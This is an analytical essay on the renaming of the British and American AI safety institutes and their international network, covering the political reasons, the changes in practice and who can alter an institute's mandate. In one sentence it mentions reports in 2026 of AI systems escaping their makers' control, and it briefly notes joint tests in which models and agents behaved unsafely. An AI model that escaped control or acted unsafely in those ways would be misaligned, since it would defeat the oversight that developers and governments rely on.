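The American announcement was more combative. In a US Department of Commerce (2025) statement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never regulated anyone. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing. It would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in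 rival states' AI systems, and track which foreign systems people were adopting and how America was doing in the competition.

The network's members confirmed its new name after talks in San Diego. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", according to the UK government. The new name omits the word "safety", which MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

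Most members did not follow the British and American example. The Canadian, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes kept "safety" in their names, and the French institute and the EU's AI Office had never used the word. Australia had belonged to the network from the start without an institute of its own. In November 2025, a few weeks before the network dropped "safety" from its own name, Australia announced that it would set up an AI Safety Institute. Outside the network, Germany chose "security" for the institute it decided in 2026 to create.

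### The case that governments withdrew

The three changes all went in the same direction and came within ten months, starting just after Donald Trump returned to the White House. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Kore and Dhawan regret in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the summit reduced safety to a side event. Britain renamed its institute a few days after the summit.

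Kore and Dhawan also list changes to the British institute's website. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and deleted references to AI creating "unequal outcomes". It also replaced a mention of public accountability with one of keeping the public "safe and secure". Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected that the government had removed bias from the institute's remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed. The research institute AI Now was more worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory. It took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where the models' weaknesses could threaten national security.

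Carvao (2025) argued that the American institute's new name marked a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's statement supports this fairly directly.

The best evidence about the network is how its two leading members now describe it. The British announcement of December 2025 uses the word "safety" only when it gives the network's old name, and CAISI's statement of February 2026, which NIST published, does not use the word. Neither statement mentions risk. In the Seoul statement of May 2024, leaders had talked about monitoring harms and safety incidents. In February 2026 the members had not agreed on whether an evaluation should start from an account of how the thing it measures could cause harm. Some evaluations only measure general ability, so there are good reasons to doubt that all of them should, but a group whose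 shared aim was safety would probably find the question easier.

### The case that the names caught up with the work

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said at the time of the change that its focus had been on security "from the start". Bias was never its main subject, and its tests in 2024 already covered cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Those same dangers make up most of CAISI's list.

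Some advocates of AI safety also accepted this account of the American change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had some reason to be polite, since it wanted the administration to keep the institute, but the administration could have closed the institute and did not.

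The network's old name was never very accurate, since one member was a regulator and another had no institute. By December 2025 the members had published three joint exercises, all mainly about how to test AI, and the new name's "measurement, evaluation and science" describes them fairly well. The new name may also have protected the network. If "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, American officials could more easily defend belonging to a group with a purely scientific name.

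The members had already discussed their political differences by then. When they met in Vancouver in 2025, they agreed to keep working together on safety research even though their governments' approaches were diverging, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

### What changed in practice

Britain mostly fits the second account. Five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, so its interests evidently extend beyond crime and terrorism. Its staff also grew considerably. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and it develops and tests ways to reduce them. The critics were right about bias, though. For anyone who counts discrimination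 as a safety problem, the change was a loss that the institute's growth does not offset.

The American case is worse, and the new name is only a small part of the evidence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

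Despite this, CAISI may still be testing. Some people told the Associated Press that the centre might even gain influence and money by working more closely with the White House. But foreign institutes can learn little from CAISI's results unless it publishes them or shares them privately.

The Trump administration's wider policy also relies more on companies than on testers. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

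The centre's second renaming, in autumn 2026, only followed the president's order to say "super intelligence", which is a reason not to read too much into names. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes a reporter asking Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be to blame for a nationwide grounding of flights that November. Mullin first corrected the wording: "We call it 'SI' around here." The exchange illustrates the president's authority over his officials, but it doesn't show what the centre tests.

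The network kept meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph of nine officials at the Vancouver meeting, including the heads of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. The members met again in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI, they then arranged to meet at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to compare lessons and choose priorities for the next phase. UK AISI also reported that they met in Seoul in July 2026 with people from industry and civil society, where they showed each other testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents.

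The members' output has changed more than the frequency of their meetings. Up to July 2025 they published the results of joint tests, including some unflattering findings about how often models and agents behaved unsafely. Since the renaming they have published advice on how to evaluate, and they do not seem to have run another joint exercise. The results of the last exercise came out five months before the renaming, so the renaming did not cause this change. But the change makes the narrower name more accurate now than when the members chose it.

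The American role in the network changed in the same way. The United States helped lead the pilot exercise but was not listed as a participant in the third. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, and the members based their first guide on CAISI's draft. In its February 2026 statement, CAISI took credit for founding the network, although this happened under the Biden administration, when the institute still had its old name. CAISI tied its participation to Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and said it would continue to advocate for "U.S. interests" at the network's meetings.

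Every member presumably looks after its own country's interests in such meetings, so the American statement is partly just franker than the others. It also commits CAISI to "gold-standard measurement science", which a British or Japanese official could readily endorse. But it includes no aim that the ten members share beyond good measurement. The claim that governments withdrew is most defensible if it means that the network's two leading members stopped describing safety as the purpose of working together. Governments went on testing for dangerous capabilities at home, and Britain and Japan put much more money into that testing.

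### Who can change an institute's mandate

Kyle could redefine the British institute's purpose in a speech. As Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, shows, he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee to explain the new name ten days after he had announced it. Parliament did not have to approve anything. The following year, the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and split up the department that had run it, in a reorganisation that the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes. Lutnick likewise changed the American institute's name and tasks on his own authority. Not every member is so easy to redirect:

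| Body | What its task rests on | Who can change the task |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Government policy | A minister or the prime minister |
| CAISI | Government policy | The commerce secretary or the president |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act, for its enforcement duties | The European Parliament and national governments, by amending the Act |
| The network | Its members' agreement | The members |
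| Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor | An act of Parliament | Parliament |
| CERN | A treaty | All its member states together |

The bank supervisor is the most useful comparison with the British institute because both are in the same country. By law, the supervisor's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises. A minister who preferred growth could criticise it and ask Parliament for a new law, but could not remove "safety" from its objective by announcing the change at a conference. When such a supervisor promises its partners in the Basel Committee that it will apply a standard, they can expect it to keep that promise even if the minister changes.

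CERN's convention protects its purpose more strongly still. It excludes work for military requirements and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Every member state must accept any amendment. Britain's AI institute set up a partnership with the country's defence laboratory in 2025. If Britain wanted CERN to do the same, it would have to persuade 24 other governments. A state that dislikes the terms can leave, but it cannot change them for everyone else. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and CERN's mandate stayed the same in between.

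The bill that would give CAISI its own statute would make another change like that of June 2025 harder, but it could not stop a president from ignoring the centre. USAID had a basis in an act of Congress, and the Trump administration still cancelled most of its programmes. Governments can also cut a body's funding or appoint a head who does not believe in its work.

Flexible mandates have advantages too. Britain set up its institute and expanded it within about two years, and Japan could decide to multiply its institute's budget when it realised how far behind it was. Negotiating a treaty organisation would have taken longer. AI also changes so fast that an institute with a fixed list of tasks from 2023 might now be testing for the wrong things.

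For the network, though, the flexibility means that any agreement among members lasts only as long as each government's current policy. This would be a serious weakness in a regulatory network, because companies and foreign governments need to know that a common rule will still apply after the next election. It would be nearly as bad for a joint laboratory whose experiments take years. It matters much less for a group that compares test methods, because if one member loses interest, the others can go on using the method.

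### Whether the network survived because there was little to leave

The network kept all ten members while its most powerful member renamed its institute twice, but this may not reflect strong political support. Members pay no dues, lend no staff and have no obligations to each other, so a government that had lost interest would gain almost nothing by leaving.

American policy elsewhere supports this explanation. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization, and one of his complaints was how much it had to pay. The network had no fixed contributions for him to object to. The United States did often give up what it had contributed to the network. Its name disappeared from the joint exercises, and its pledge for research on AI-generated content depended on USAID, which the administration was dismantling. The pledge was lost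 for reasons unrelated to the network, but under a treaty with fixed contributions, the government would at least have had to decide whether to keep paying.

However, the explanation goes too far if it treats the network's survival as worthless. Informal groups can end without anyone leaving, because officials stop attending. CAISI instead organised a meeting, brought in industry and offered its own draft as a starting point, with a very small budget. The other members spent the following months turning shared points into a guide. They evidently wanted something from each other, most likely comparable ways of testing AI.

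The network's informality probably helped keep the United States in, and the other members may have accepted a narrower agenda in exchange. If the network had made a firm commitment to reduce AI risks, the new administration would have had to accept it, renegotiate it or leave. Without one, the network could change its name and talk about measurement instead. It is hard to tell whether the other members accepted this reluctantly, since several had preferred technical work from the beginning.

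Political interest in AI risks has grown again since then, at least in Britain. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister says he now sits at the cabinet table and that the government will legislate "wherever necessary". He compares the present with the 1830s, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors to enforce them. Britain's AI institute, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts but no general AI law for them to enforce.

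Narayan also announced that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that the institute would help shape a common understanding of technical standards. The G20 includes China and India, which are outside the network, and its meetings bring together leaders who can commit their governments. Britain could introduce the network's methods to this larger group. It could also decide that the G20 is a better place to discuss political questions and leave the network to specialists.
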